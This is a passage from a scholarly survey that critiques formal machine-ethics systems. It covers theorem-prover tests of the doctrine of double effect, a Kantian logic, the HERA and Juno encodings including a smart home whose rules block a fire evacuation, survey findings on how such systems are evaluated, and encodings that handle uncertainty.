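The intention that F3a requires comes from a formula in the description, where the programmer states that the agent ought to save both P1 and P2 in this trolley case. The agent knows its situation and believes that it has this duty, so the rule above derives that it intends to save them. If the programmer deletes the duty, no other formula supplies a good intention, and throwing the switch fails F3a even though the tracks, the people and the deaths are the same.

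Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say they would prefer the agent to derive the duty from more basic premises. They defend supplying it by saying that experimenters also explicitly ask human subjects to save the people. That is a weak defence for these two cases, since Hauser and colleagues asked whether the action was morally permissible. A person can answer that question without having a duty to act, and many people who think the bystander may throw the switch would deny that the bystander must.

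The derived intention also needs a step that the paper does not print before it can satisfy F3a. The intention is a single statement covering both people at all times, while F3a requires an intention about a particular fluent at a particular time. The appendix gives only a selection of DCEC's rules, and none of them splits an intention into parts. The missing rule must not imply that agents intend everything they know will follow from carrying out their intentions. Otherwise, the bystander would intend P3's death and fail F3b.

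The programmer also supplies the utilities, the threshold and the axioms for non-effects. These axioms let the prover derive, for example, that if nobody acts, the trolley is at position 23 at time 23. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord assume that a utility function exists and set aside where it comes from.

This work lets the system represent a bystander who throws the switch out of hatred, which the 2015 program could not do. If the programmer adds the intention that P3 be dead, F3b fails and the action becomes impermissible.

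### When a missing proof counts in the agent's favour

The theorem-prover version still makes the closed-world assumption. An action passes F1 when the prover cannot derive a prohibition, and a harm counts as unintended under F3b when the prover cannot derive an intention to cause it. If the programmer forgets to forbid pushing people off bridges, pushing passes F1, as it does in the published simulation. If nobody records the second car's preferences, hitting the dog passes F3b. F3a, however, requires a proof of a good intention, so an action fails F3a when the prover cannot derive one.

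Govindarajulu and Bringsjord recognise part of this problem. They want to use their tests as a layer on top of other AI systems, and say that the layer must have access to those systems' intentions and prohibitions and that their method cannot verify a complete black box. Asking a system what it intends would mean relying on its honesty.

Tests that depend on the absence of a proof, such as F1 and F3b, have a further difficulty. The paper mentions that first-order logic is undecidable and treats this mainly as a matter of efficiency. Given enough time, a prover can find any first-order proof that exists, but no general method can always confirm that none exists. If a programmer sets a time limit, a prohibition that takes too long to derive has the same effect as no prohibition. The answer set programs avoid this problem because they have finitely many people, places and times, so a solver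 can check every case.

The formula for F1 in the preprint also has one negation too many. Read literally, it lets an action pass if the prover cannot show that the action is *not* forbidden, so an explicitly forbidden action would pass and an explicitly permitted one would fail. The prose makes the intended meaning clear, but the conference version repeats the extra negation in the prohibitions it lists among the things a system must expose. Neither trolley case, as described, includes a formula that forbids or permits the action, so the published verdicts do not depend on which reading the code followed.

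### Deleting the victim from the description

F4 requires a way to test whether the harm was a means to the good effect. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's test removes every formula that names anyone or anything involved in the harm, then checks whether the good effect still follows. If it does, the harm was a side effect; otherwise, it was a means.

In a much simplified form, the footbridge description contains these facts:

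```
at(trolley, main, 0).   at(p1, main, 4).   at(p2, main, 5).
at(p3, bridge, 0).      push(p3, main, 3).
```

In the pushing case, the harm is P3's death, so the test deletes the two facts that name P3. Nothing then stops the trolley, and it kills P1 and P2. The rescue depended on P3, so the death was a means and pushing fails F4. In the switch case, the test deletes `at(p3, side, 3)` but keeps `switch(main, side)`. The trolley still turns and P1 and P2 survive, so the death was a side effect.

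This is close to Thomson's question of whether the rescue would work if the one person vanished. It also avoids a problem with Pereira and Saptawijaya's counterfactual test, whose verdict in the loop case depends on whether the programmer blocks the man's death or the trolley's collision with him. Deletion removes both because both refer to the man.

The printed formula again differs from the explanation. It defines the set of formulas that do not name the victim and subtracts that set from the whole description, which leaves only the formulas that do. The conference version has the same definition and appears to make the same subtraction. If the formula is applied literally, the footbridge test would delete the trolley and keep P3, so nobody would be in danger and pushing would pass. The reported failure of pushing fits the explanation, so the code presumably followed that rather than the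 printed formula.

### The same facts in one formula or two

Even with that correction, the test's result depends on how the programmer divides facts into formulas. One formula stating "A and B" is logically equivalent to two formulas stating A and B separately, but the deletion test removes a whole formula if any part of it names the victim.

Suppose the programmer records everyone's starting position in one formula:

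```
at(p1, main, 4) and at(p2, main, 5) and at(p3, bridge, 0).
```

This formula names P3, so the test deletes it, along with the information that P1 and P2 are on the track. I worked through the result by hand. The trolley now runs along a track with nobody on it, so the prover cannot derive that P1 or P2 dies, and P3's death no longer counts as a means. Pushing therefore passes F4, and because it already passes the other tests, the system permits it.

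Joining two facts in one formula can also reverse the verdict on throwing the switch. If a single formula records both that P3 is on the side track and that the agent throws the switch, deleting that formula leaves the trolley on the main track. P1 and P2 then die, so P3's death counts as a means and switching becomes impermissible. In both cases, the original and changed descriptions describe exactly the same situation.

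Giving one person two names causes a similar problem. If the programmer writes `push(heavy_man, main, 3)` and separately records that the heavy man is P3, the push is not deleted and the trolley still stops in the basic test. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord therefore assume that everything has only one name. For use without that assumption, they give a second definition that also deletes formulas containing any other name the prover can show refers to the victim. This corrects the case above, provided the programmer has recorded that the heavy man is P3.

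They call their means test "far from perfect" but good enough for a first attempt. They illustrate a weakness with someone who breaks a window with a bat. Because the window is involved in the blow, the test deletes it along with the bat, which leaves no window to break.

The weakness is more serious when the same person suffers the harm and receives the benefit. For example, a medicine may first cause nausea and then cure the patient. Deleting every formula that names the patient also deletes the cure. When the test is applied by hand, the nausea therefore counts as a means, and giving the medicine fails F4. In the two trolley cases, no one is both harmed and helped.

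The test can also fail when either of two people would be enough to stop the trolley. Suppose an agent opens a trapdoor under two heavy people to save five others, for a net utility of 5 − 2 = 3 per step. If separate facts place the two people on the trapdoor, deleting one fact leaves the other person to stop the trolley, so neither death counts as a means. The system then permits dropping both, although it would forbid dropping either one alone. If a single formula places both people there, deleting it removes both at once, and the system correctly forbids the action.

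For planning programs, which choose a sequence of actions to reach a goal, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord sketch a different means test. A harm is a means to a good effect if the harm is a precondition of one action in the plan and the good effect results from a later action. The test checks the order of the two actions, but not whether the earlier one contributed to the later one. Suppose a robot injures someone, calls an ambulance for that person, and then frees two people from the track. The injury is a precondition of calling the ambulance, so the test classes it as a means to freeing the two, even if the robot could have freed them without making the call.

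### Triple effect and self-sacrifice

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that their formalization also covers Kamm's doctrine of triple effect, which they take to allow harm as a means as long as the agent does not explicitly intend it. They say only that it does so "through" the condition on means, presumably because leaving out F4 gives the weaker doctrine. They did not simulate the loop. Applying the tests by hand gives these verdicts:

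| Case | Net utility per step | Harm is a means | With F4 | Without F4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 1 | no | permissible | permissible |
| Footbridge | 1 | yes | impermissible | permissible |
| Loop | 1 | yes | impermissible | permissible |
| Empty side track | 2 | no harm | permissible | permissible |
| Three people on the side track | −1 | no | impermissible | impermissible |

Neither version of the formalization distinguishes the loop case from the footbridge case, which triple effect is meant to do. Both cases are impermissible with F4 and permissible without it. The agent's only intentions come from the duty to save P1 and P2, and no printed rule derives an intention to use P3 from the decision to push P3. The programmer would have to add that intention to the footbridge case but not to the loop case, much as ACORDA's labels are added. RAIR Lab (2022), the publication list of Bringsjord's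 laboratory, includes a separate 2018 paper by Peveler, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord on automating triple effect.

Another extension deals with self-sacrifice. Ordinary double effect forbids an agent to save others by jumping in front of the trolley, because the agent's own death would be the means of rescue. *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) summarises a revised doctrine that makes an exception if the agent knows that the bad effects fall only on itself. The revised doctrine also requires only that the agent *believe* that the action is not forbidden and that its net utility is high enough, not that these beliefs be true.

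This exception needs an operator for beliefs about oneself, because an agent might know that a person called P3 will die without realising that it is itself P3. The agent must also know that nobody else will be harmed. An empty list of other victims is enough only if the agent knows that the list is complete. The doctrine still requires a net benefit. With the utilities and threshold from the trolley simulations, someone who dies to save one other person scores 0, so the system does not permit the sacrifice.

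### Automating the proofs

The 2019 paper also sets out shadowing step by step, for a small fragment of DCEC with operators for belief, obligation and goals. The prover stops without a proof when the rules for belief and obligation add no new formulas. Govindarajulu and colleagues present this as a sketch of an algorithm and leave a proof that it is sound and complete for later. The fragment lacks the operator for beliefs about oneself, so it cannot express the self-sacrifice exception.

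They also want a prover to explain its reasoning and to find the most ethical action in a situation, not just check one action at a time. Other work from the group deals with what an agent doesn't know for certain. *Strength Factors* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) adds degrees of uncertainty, which the double-effect system lacks, to this family of logics. *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) considers an agent that must solve an ethical problem using reports from several other agents.

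### Kant's universal law and hand-written causes

Olson's (2026) logic in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* has a similar division of labour, but for a different moral theory. It formalises Kant's principle that people should act only on maxims they could also will as universal laws. A maxim combines an action with a purpose, such as making a false promise to get money. Olson objects to machine ethics programs that start from a list of moral rules, such as "do not lie", and wants the verdict to follow from Kant's principle and ordinary facts.

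The logic has an explicit operator for causal laws, `causes(Action, Result)`. In the main example, Karli considers borrowing travel money from Jan with a promise to repay that she does not intend to keep. Olson adds three background facts:

1. Someone else also wants travel money.
2. Promising to repay causes a person to get the money only if the lender believes the promise.
3. Lenders believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones.

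In the test's hypothetical world, everyone who wants travel money makes false promises. Someone therefore makes one (first fact), lenders stop believing promises (third fact), and promising no longer gets anyone money (second fact). But acting on the maxim presupposes that Karli's promise will get her the money. This contradiction makes the maxim impermissible.

Olson writes the causal facts separately for each example, and the logic has no way of discovering causal laws itself. Its only rule for deriving something from a causal law is that if an action causes a result and the agent does the action, the result occurs.

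These facts affect the verdict as much as a moral rule would. In another example, Karli considers murdering a rival for a job. The proof of a contradiction depends on the fact that murdering rivals secures a job only if nobody murders the new employee. Without it, no contradiction follows, and working through the logic by hand shows that it permits the murder. Olson's cautious default makes a maxim impermissible if the logic cannot prove it permissible. But the default does not help here, because the main rule makes a maxim permissible whenever no contradiction follows.

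The third background fact in the promise example is also too strong. It implies that a single false promise anywhere destroys belief in all promises. Karli's own false promise is therefore enough to produce a contradiction even if nobody else acts on her maxim, although the contradiction is supposed to depend on the maxim being a universal law. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional breaches, and plans to add quantifiers such as "most" and "few" to express this.

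The logic also assumes that an agent who wills something wills everything it implies. If the background facts imply that P1 and P2 will survive only if P3 dies, an agent who wills the rescue wills P3's death. This removes the distinction between intended and merely foreseen harm, which F3b is meant to preserve.

Olson also supplies the maxims and recognises that their wording could change the verdict. If the murder were described as "Karli destroys a collection of cells", the logic might permit it. Philosophers have argued that choosing the right description takes moral judgment, so Olson concludes that the logic reduces the need for people to encode their moral intuitions but may not remove it.

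## 2017 to 2025: a house that would not evacuate, and how encodings are checked

*The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) describes HERA, short for hybrid ethical reasoning agents, as a software library for robots. HERA judges one description of a situation by several moral principles, including utilitarianism and double effect. Like Olson's logic, it takes its causal facts from whoever writes the example. Lindner and Bentzen later helped to rebuild it as part of a system called Juno. In one Juno encoding, a house has to evacuate people from a fire at night. The principle of double effect ruled out the evacuation because the encoding assigned a cost of 1 to having the lights on.

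### Causes as equations

A HERA encoding lists the available actions and their possible consequences. Each consequence has one equation, which fixes whether it happens given the actions and the other consequences, and the equations may not run in a circle. The programmer also assigns utilities and lists what the agent intends by each action. Written as rules with readable names, the equations for the switch case are:

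```
one_dies :- throw.
five_die :- not throw.
```

Each equation holds in both directions, so the five die if and only if the agent does not throw the switch. The one person's death has a utility of −1 and the five deaths have −5, while survival has +1 and +5 respectively. The agent throws the switch intending the five to survive. As in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's model, the programmer supplies the outcomes directly.

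HERA uses a but-for test of cause, the simple counterfactual definition that Berreby and colleagues rejected. To check whether X caused Y, the program sets X to false, ignores X's own equation and recalculates whatever depends on X, to see whether Y still occurs. (Read literally, the formula printed in 2017 leaves every other variable at its old value, in which case nothing would ever cause anything else. The published verdicts show that the software recalculates.)

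In HERA's version of double effect, a harm is a means if it causes something good. In the switch case, setting the one person's death to false leaves the switch thrown and the five alive, so the death is a side effect. The other conditions also hold, with a total utility of 5 − 1 = 4, so throwing the switch is permissible.

In another of Lindner and colleagues' examples, an overloaded boat is about to sink, and throwing the biggest person overboard would save the other three. Double effect permits this because that person would drown anyway, so under the but-for test, throwing them overboard does not cause their death. In a third example, a care robot tells the elderly Mr. Smith that it will go to the junkyard unless he exercises. The lie gives him a false belief (−1), which motivates him to exercise, which makes him healthy (+5). Without the false belief he would not become healthy, so the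 belief is a means and double effect forbids the lie. Utilitarianism permits acting in all three cases.

The loop and the footbridge are not among these examples, but both are easy to write. The table gives verdicts worked out by hand:

| Case | The five die if | What has a utility of −1 | Verdict on acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | the agent doesn't throw the switch | the one person's death | permissible |
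| Loop | the agent doesn't throw the switch, or the trolley doesn't hit the one person | the collision | impermissible |
| Footbridge, first encoding | the trolley doesn't hit the man | the collision | impermissible |
| Footbridge, second encoding | the trolley doesn't hit the man | his death, which the collision causes | permissible |

The two footbridge encodings produce the same events as each other if the agent pushes, and also if the agent doesn't. They differ only in whether they assign the −1 to the collision or to the death. The second encoding makes the man's death a side effect, because his body would have stopped the trolley even if he had survived. This is the problem of closeness again, and the programmer settles it here by choosing which event gets the −1.

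Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that having to engineer these models is a limitation. Lindner and Bentzen's *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018) adds a Kantian principle to HERA, but the user still writes the causal model before HERA checks anything. Nallur objected in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) that an autonomous agent using HERA cannot change its causal model in response to new information or a new environment.

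### The lights and the fire

Juno partly addresses Nallur's objection. *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, by Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, describes the 2021 version, in which an encoding includes background facts, such as whether there is a fire. The programmer can write updates that change utilities, goals or facts in a particular context. At night, for example, an update can assign zero value to being able to see. The causal equations stay the same in every context. Juno also infers each action's goals from a general list, counting every item that the action causes. Dennis and colleagues added this because users found it hard to specify goals for each action.

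Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, printed a simplified encoding of a smart home that follows double effect. It is dark and there is a fire. The house can turn on the lights, attempt an evacuation, do both or do neither. With shortened names, the rules are:

```
lights_on :- turn_on.
can_see :- lights_on.          can_see :- daylight.
leave :- evacuate, can_see.
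safe :- leave.                 safe :- not danger.
```

Having the lights on has a utility of −1, because this consumes resources, and people being safe has a utility of 10. The house turns on the lights intending them to be on, and attempts an evacuation intending people to leave.

In the printed encoding, no rule determines `danger`, although Dennis and Fisher require an equation for every consequence. *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, an earlier set of slides by Dennis, gives the rule as `danger :- fire`. The printed encoding also omits `daylight` from the background facts and gives no utility for leaving the house. Its definitions allow only one action at a time, but the example needs two.

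The check below uses that rule and makes `daylight` false. It gives a utility of 0 to anything without a listed one, and assumes that doing both actions combines their intentions. Worked through by hand, turning on the lights and evacuating gives these results:

| Condition | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The action itself is not bad | passes | neither action has a cost of its own |
| 2. No intended consequence is bad | fails | the house intends the lights to be on (−1) |
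| 3. Some intended consequence is good | fails | it intends only the lights being on (−1) and people leaving (0) |
| 4. No bad consequence causes a good one | fails | without the lights, nobody can see, leave or be safe |
| 5. The total utility is positive | passes | 10 − 1 = 9 |

Dennis and Fisher mention only condition 4. They had wanted the house to turn on the lights and evacuate, and say they had not fully understood the conditions of double effect.

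The other three options fail too. Turning on the lights without evacuating lowers total utility by 1 and saves nobody, evacuating in the dark achieves nothing, and doing neither has no good effect. When Juno finds no permissible action, it does nothing by default, so the people stay in the burning house. As printed, the encoding even forbids evacuating in daylight. The house would need no lights and total utility would be 10, but the evacuation's only intended consequence, people leaving, has a utility of 0, so condition 3 fails.

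Condition 4 ignores the size of utilities. If the lights had a utility of minus a thousandth and safety had a utility of a million, the evacuation would still fail the condition. The printed formula is also stricter than Dennis and Fisher's description of it, because it forbids a bad consequence from causing either a neutral one or a good one. Lindner and colleagues' formula forbids only the latter. This difference can reverse the verdict in a trolley problem. If a programmer adds to the switch case that the one person's death leads a coroner to write a report with a utility of 0, a check by hand shows that the 2024 formula forbids throwing the switch.

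### Moving the cost downstream

Dennis and Fisher report that the researchers who built Juno could not agree on a satisfactory solution. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating resource use as a further consequence of the lights being on. This adds the rule `resources_used :- lights_on` and moves the −1 from `lights_on` to `resources_used`.

A check by hand shows that the change fixes two of the three failures. Condition 2 now holds because having the lights on is neutral, and condition 4 now holds because people would still get out if the lights used no resources. Condition 3 still fails unless the programmer lists people's safety as an intended consequence of the evacuation or gives leaving a positive utility. With safety listed, turning on the lights and evacuating passes all five conditions and is the only permissible option.

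The fuller encoding in Dennis's slides needs another repair, because it also gives leaving the house a utility of −1. People become safe by leaving, so condition 4 forbids evacuation by day as well as by night. *Verifiable Machine Ethics* (Dennis 2023) repeats these numbers. The case study by Dennis and colleagues avoids the problem with an update that sets the utility of leaving to 0 when there is a fire.

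Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, offer some help in deciding whether the repair is a correction or just fits the encoding to the verdict its programmers wanted. They distinguish a model's equations from its variables. Once someone has chosen the variables, there is a fact about which equations are right, because the equations predict the results of interventions. The choice of variables is partly subjective, and Halpern and Pearl say in *Causes and Explanations* that it depends to some extent on the model's purpose. But Halpern and Hitchcock think people can still defend or attack a choice on rational grounds, as a lawyer must when arguing that faulty brakes caused an accident.

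Halpern and Hitchcock give an example close to the loop case. An engineer switches a train from the right track to the left, the tracks rejoin, and the train arrives on time. If the only variable for the route is the position of the switch, throwing it cannot be a cause of the arrival. A modeller who wants to allow for a blocked track needs more variables. Separate variables for the train being on the left track and being on the right track would be a poor choice, because the train can't be on both. Halpern and Hitchcock recommend variables for whether each track is blocked, since these can vary independently.

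By that standard, the smart home encoding needs separate variables for light and environmental damage. A house with solar panels can have light with little damage, and a heater can do damage without giving light. Dennis and colleagues say that turning on the lights is slightly bad because it harms the environment. If that is the reason for the −1, the original encoding attached it to the wrong variable, and moving it to environmental damage corrects the mistake.

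The new equation must also have the causal order right. If `resources_used` means the electricity that the lamps consume, the order is backwards, because a lamp shines only while it draws current. Under the more accurate rule `lights_on :- electricity_used`, using electricity, which carries the −1, is again a means to safety, so condition 4 forbids the evacuation. The repair works only if the −1 belongs to an effect of the lights being on, such as emissions or the electricity bill.

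Adding variables can also change what counts as a cause. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (Halpern, 2014) studies this for a more elaborate definition of cause than the but-for test. As a modeller adds variables, the answer to whether one event caused another can alternate between yes and no infinitely often, even if the relations between the original variables stay the same. If the definition also takes into account which possibilities are normal, the answer can change only from yes to no.

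HERA's but-for test is more stable than that. Adding a variable that preserves the old relations cannot change what happens when the program sets an old variable to false. The lights being on is therefore still a cause of people's safety in the repaired encoding. The verdict changes only because this encoding attaches the negative utility to a different variable.

The same move could excuse many other harmful means. In the lying example, a programmer could add the rule `wronged :- false_belief` and move the −1 from Mr. Smith's false belief to his being wronged. Checked by hand, the lie then passes all five conditions, with a total of 5 − 1 = 4. The second footbridge encoding likewise moves the negative value from the collision to the death. Someone could object that having a false belief is itself a harm to Mr. Smith, whereas having a light on harms nobody. That may be right, but it is a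 judgment about what is bad, which can't be derived from the causal equations.

The case for the repair therefore depends on the reason for the original cost. The house now evacuates, but this adds no support, because Dennis and Fisher proposed the change to get that result. A stronger test would be to write a rule for placing costs and apply it to cases nobody had in mind when writing it.

### Why approval is not enough

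Dennis and Fisher use the smart home to show that stakeholder approval does not make a system correct by construction or remove the need for further verification. Supporters of explicit encodings claim that stakeholders can read an encoding and "sign off" that it reflects their values. In the smart home's encoding, each line looks reasonable on its own, since lights use resources, people need light to see, and safety matters much more than electricity. The developers missed that, under double effect, these lines together forbid the evacuation, and a stakeholder could approve every line without noticing it either.

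No stakeholders took part in this example, so it does not show how often they would miss such a problem. But one case is enough to refute the claim that approval guarantees correctness. Dennis and Fisher consider the reply that developers should elicit people's requirements more rigorously. They answer that this is not always possible, for instance when a system adapts to its users' values over time.

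They propose verifying two kinds of property and use model checking for both in their own work. A model checker explores every possible run of a model and tests whether a stated property holds in all of them. If the property fails, the checker can return a counterexample.

The first kind of property is whether a program applies its ethical theory correctly. In one project, a robot tried to keep a person away from danger and ranked its possible tasks by Asimov's laws, which put human safety first, obedience second and the robot's own survival third. The researchers gave the ranking component two or three tasks with every possible combination of rankings. They proved, for example, that it broke the third law only if every other option broke the first or second. This showed that the program followed the laws, but did not show whether the laws matched anyone's values.

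The second kind tests the ethical rules themselves against scenarios in which people have already decided on the right action. In another project, an uncrewed aircraft had to make an emergency landing. Its policy ranked harm to people as worst, followed by harm to animals, damage to the aircraft and damage to property. The researchers varied which of four landing sites were available and checked, among other things, that the aircraft landed on an empty public road only if no empty field was available.

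Only the second kind of check would detect the fault in the smart home. The reasoner applied condition 4 correctly, so it would pass a check of its implementation, but a check that the house always evacuates in a fire would fail, with a fire at night as the counterexample. Dennis and colleagues proved this property for the utilitarian and Kantian versions of Juno, but report no such proof for double effect.

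Even that proof establishes only that if the system believes there is a fire, it eventually attempts an evacuation. Juno uses the closed-world assumption when it checks which contexts apply, so if a smoke detector fails and nothing else reports the fire, Juno proceeds as if there were none. The property still holds in that case, because Juno never believes there is a fire.

A model checker also cannot test different values of a fact unless the encoding includes a variable for it. In the printed rules, turning on the lights always works. If the cost were corrected, a checker could prove that the house gets everyone out at night, even though a real fire might have cut the power.

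### How researchers evaluate these programs

*Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 49 papers describing 48 systems. More than half of the papers had no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a few example scenarios. Of the rest, about half tested the system against an outside standard, such as expert judgments or the law, and about half used a formal proof.

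The survey's classification suggests that the programs discussed so far were weakly evaluated. It lists Pereira and Saptawijaya's 2007 work under "face validity", meaning that the results of a few examples looked reasonable. It lists example scenarios for Berreby and colleagues' 2017 framework and no evaluation for HERA. It counts Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's system as evaluated by logical proof, but those proofs derive verdicts from the programmers' formulas. Tolmeijer and colleagues note that this type of evaluation assumes a correct and widely accepted specification, and that someone still needs to check that a logically valid system behaves as expected in different cases.

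Five years later, *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar pattern. Of the papers examined that start from an ethical theory or explicit rules, nearly 50% had no evaluation, whereas most papers on systems that learn from data had one. Zhong and colleagues do not count a worked example as an evaluation, and they describe their selection of papers as representative, not exhaustive. The two surveys' percentages therefore do not show whether practice improved between them.

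Zhong and colleagues also found no standard metric. Researchers often design their own scenarios and criteria, so results from different systems are rarely comparable. Some groups have published shared collections of dilemmas and tools for generating test cases, but few researchers have adopted them. A shared collection of trolley stories would not completely solve the problem, because each group would still have to translate the stories into its own encoding.

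### The circularity objection

If a programmer adjusts an encoding until it gives the same verdict as most people in a survey, the match does not confirm the encoding or the moral principle in it. Suppose a programmer knows that most people reject pushing the man off the footbridge, and writes an encoding that gives the verdict "impermissible". Had the verdict been "permissible", the programmer could have moved the −1 from the death to the collision and tried again.

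The objection applies even when programmers act in good faith and use labels less blatant than ACORDA's `i_kill`. They choose the variables, utilities and intentions knowing the answer the program is meant to give, and they usually have several reasonable options. A program that has to match only a handful of well-known cases can get them all right for reasons that would fail on the next one. The reversals in earlier sections, such as the one when Jack is heavy, are examples.

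One reply is that philosophers' thought experiments stipulate their facts too. Thomson declares that the large man is heavy enough to stop the trolley. Nobody calls the footbridge case circular for this, because fixing the facts lets readers concentrate on the moral question. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord give a version of this reply when they defend their stipulated duty to save people.

The comparison is fair for facts such as the man's weight, but not for everything in an encoding. Thomson stipulates the physical situation and leaves readers to judge whether pushing is wrong. A program's author may also stipulate that the killing is intentional, that the agent has a duty, or that the harm consists in the collision and not the death, which are among the things the principle is meant to help decide. Thomson's readers can also reject the verdict she expects, whereas a program's only source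 of moral judgment is what its author wrote.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the program. Tolmeijer and colleagues report that some researchers implement ethical theories in order to understand them better. For that purpose the reply succeeds, because it is legitimate to stipulate the facts when asking what a principle implies. The smart home's developers, for example, did not deliberately encode the refusal to evacuate, and the result revealed that their version of double effect forbids even a trivial harm as a means to saving lives.

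If the aim is to explain or predict people's moral judgments, the reply fails without further evidence. Programmers would have to fix the principle and the encoding method before comparing the program's verdicts with people's answers to new cases. They would also need to check that participants accept the stipulated facts, since some participants in Hauser and colleagues' survey clearly did not.

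Other researchers study machine ethics so that machines will do less harm. The reply fails for them because a machine has to act on the facts of its actual surroundings. A programmer can stipulate that turning on the lights will let people see their way out, but in a real fire there may be too much smoke to see.

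## 2016 to 2025: encodings in which the agent does not know everything

In most of the encodings described so far, the agent has no gaps in its knowledge. Anything the programmer leaves out, such as smoke on the stairs, counts as false. Some later encodings let the agent be unsure about the facts or the effects of its actions.

### Unknown and false

Suppose the bystander at the switch can't see the side track, which is either empty or has six people on it. An ordinary logic program with the rule `clear :- not occupied` derives that the track is clear, because nothing in the program implies that it is occupied. The bystander then throws the switch to save five people, which kills six if the side track is occupied.

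Answer set programs can also use a stronger negation, `neg occupied`, which holds only when a fact or rule establishes that nobody is there. With the rule `clear :- neg occupied`, a program with no information about the track derives neither `clear` nor `occupied`. The fog program in Saptawijaya and Pereira's *Logic Programming for Modeling Morality* instead derives from the fog that the track is straight, so the agent is certain of something false rather than ignorant.

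To find out what each action might do, the programmer can make the program consider both possibilities:

```
occupied :- not neg occupied.      neg occupied :- not occupied.
```

Together with the choice between throwing the switch and waiting, these rules give four answer sets, worked out here by hand. The constraint `:- dies(six)` discards the answer set in which the agent throws the switch and the six die, but keeps the one in which the agent throws the switch and the track is empty. The program therefore permits throwing the switch, as if the agent could choose who is on the track. A sound rule has to compare actions across all the possibilities.

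A logic of knowledge represents what the agent can choose separately from what it does not know. Scherl and Levesque's version extends the situation calculus, in which a situation is the result of a history of actions. A situation is accessible if, for all the agent knows, it might be the real one, and the agent knows whatever is true in every accessible situation. Here, six people are on the side track in one accessible situation and nobody is on it in another, so the agent does not know whether the track is occupied.

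Looking changes what the agent knows and leaves the track as it was. It removes the accessible situations that disagree with what the agent sees. The number of deaths under each plan, worked out by hand, is:

| Plan | Side track empty | Six people on the side track |
|---|---|---|
| Throw the switch without looking | 0 | 6 |
| Wait | 5 | 5 |
| Look, then throw the switch only if the track is empty | 0 | 5 |

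Looking first is never worse than the other plans, but the programmer has to include it as an action and leave time for it. In Berreby and colleagues' 2015 program, an agent that spent the first time step looking would be too late to throw the switch, because the train would already have left `main(0)`. Looking is useful only if what the agent sees could change its decision. With at most one person on the side track, throwing the switch kills fewer people than waiting, whatever the agent sees.

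### A car that can look left

*Epistemic reasoning for machine ethics with situation calculus* (Pagnucco, Rajaratnam and colleagues, 2021) applied Scherl and Levesque's logic to self-driving cars and social robots. In its running example, a car cannot stop before it reaches a pedestrian, and going straight on kills that person. The car can also swerve into a side fork on the left, but it does not know that two people are crossing there. It can use its sensors to check the fork before it decides.

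Under negation as failure, a car with no information about the fork would conclude that it is empty, swerve and kill two people. If the encoding treats the fork as possibly occupied, the car can sense what is on the left, find the two pedestrians and go straight on.

Pagnucco and colleagues implement the logic as an answer set program. The programmer specifies what the agent knows at the start, the preconditions and effects of actions, a goal, and a function that measures how good an outcome is. One of their ethical rules is based only on the final outcome, and another on every sequence of actions that reaches the goal. They can also give duties priority over both rules. *Formalisation and Evaluation of Properties for Consequentialist Machine Ethics* (2024) uses the same calculus to check whether plans are permissible under several ethical principles.

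This approach relaxes the assumption that the list of facts is complete, but still assumes complete lists of effects, preconditions and options. It also needs a complete list of accessible situations. If the programmer includes only situations in which the fork is empty, the car "knows" that the fork is empty and has no reason to look. Applying the rules by hand shows that if the car looks anyway, the sensor's report removes every accessible situation, because none of them contains the two pedestrians. With no situations left, every statement is trivially true in all of them, so the car "knows" both that the fork is empty and that it is occupied. An encoding can avoid this by requiring the real situation to be accessible, but the programmer still has to think of pedestrians on the fork.

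### Probabilities at the switch and in court

Accessible situations do not distinguish a likely danger from a remote one. Pereira and Saptawijaya included a probabilistic system in their 2016 book. *Moral reasoning under uncertainty* (Han, Saptawijaya and Moniz Pereira, 2012) had already applied the approach to trolley cases.

In their version of the bystander case, the five people may help one another off the track. Each person gets help with probability 0.6 but still dies with probability 0.4 after getting it. Anyone who gets no help dies. Each person's chance of dying is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64, and the chance that all five die is 0.64⁵, or 0.107. The program multiplies this by five to get 0.54, which is less than the one death on the side track, so it selects watching over throwing the switch. If people who get help die with probability 0.6 instead, the chance that all five die rises to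 0.254. The product is then 1.27, and the program selects throwing the switch.

Han and colleagues conclude that a system has to take such levels of uncertainty into account. But the only outcome they encode for watching is the death of all five, so the program counts three or four deaths as none. In the first version, watching leads to an average of 5 × 0.64 = 3.2 deaths, calculated by hand, yet the program ranks this above a single death. The encoding no longer assumes that effects are certain, but it still assumes that its list of outcomes is complete.

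In their footbridge case, a shoved man might land near a switch, survive and turn the trolley onto an empty track, or land on the track and perhaps stop the trolley with his body. With the first settings they report, shoving has an expected utility of −0.757 and watching −0.840, so the agent shoves him. These figures correspond to a 0.5 chance of getting help, but the printed program for the five people uses 0.6. Recalculating by hand with 0.6 gives −0.539 for shoving and −0.537 for watching, which reverses the decision. The programmer also gives the man's possible revenge a utility of −10, twice as bad as five deaths. In one reported run, the man would survive the shove and save all five people, but the agent chooses their certain death because there is a 0.6 chance that he would take revenge.

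Han and colleagues also consider a jury. A man has died on the side track and Ian was on the bridge, but nobody saw what happened. Ian may have been running, and the bridge may have been slippery, each with a prior probability of 0.4. The probability that Ian shoved the man intentionally is 0.97 if neither was true, 0.55 if he was only running, 0.45 if the bridge was only slippery, and 0.05 if both were true. The program returns "guilty" above 0.95, "not guilty" below 0.6, and no verdict in between. The table compares its results with a closed-world version, worked out by hand, in which anything the jury has not observed is false.

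| Evidence | Program's probability and verdict | Closed-world version |
|---|---|---|
| Running, slippery | 0.05, not guilty | 0.05, not guilty |
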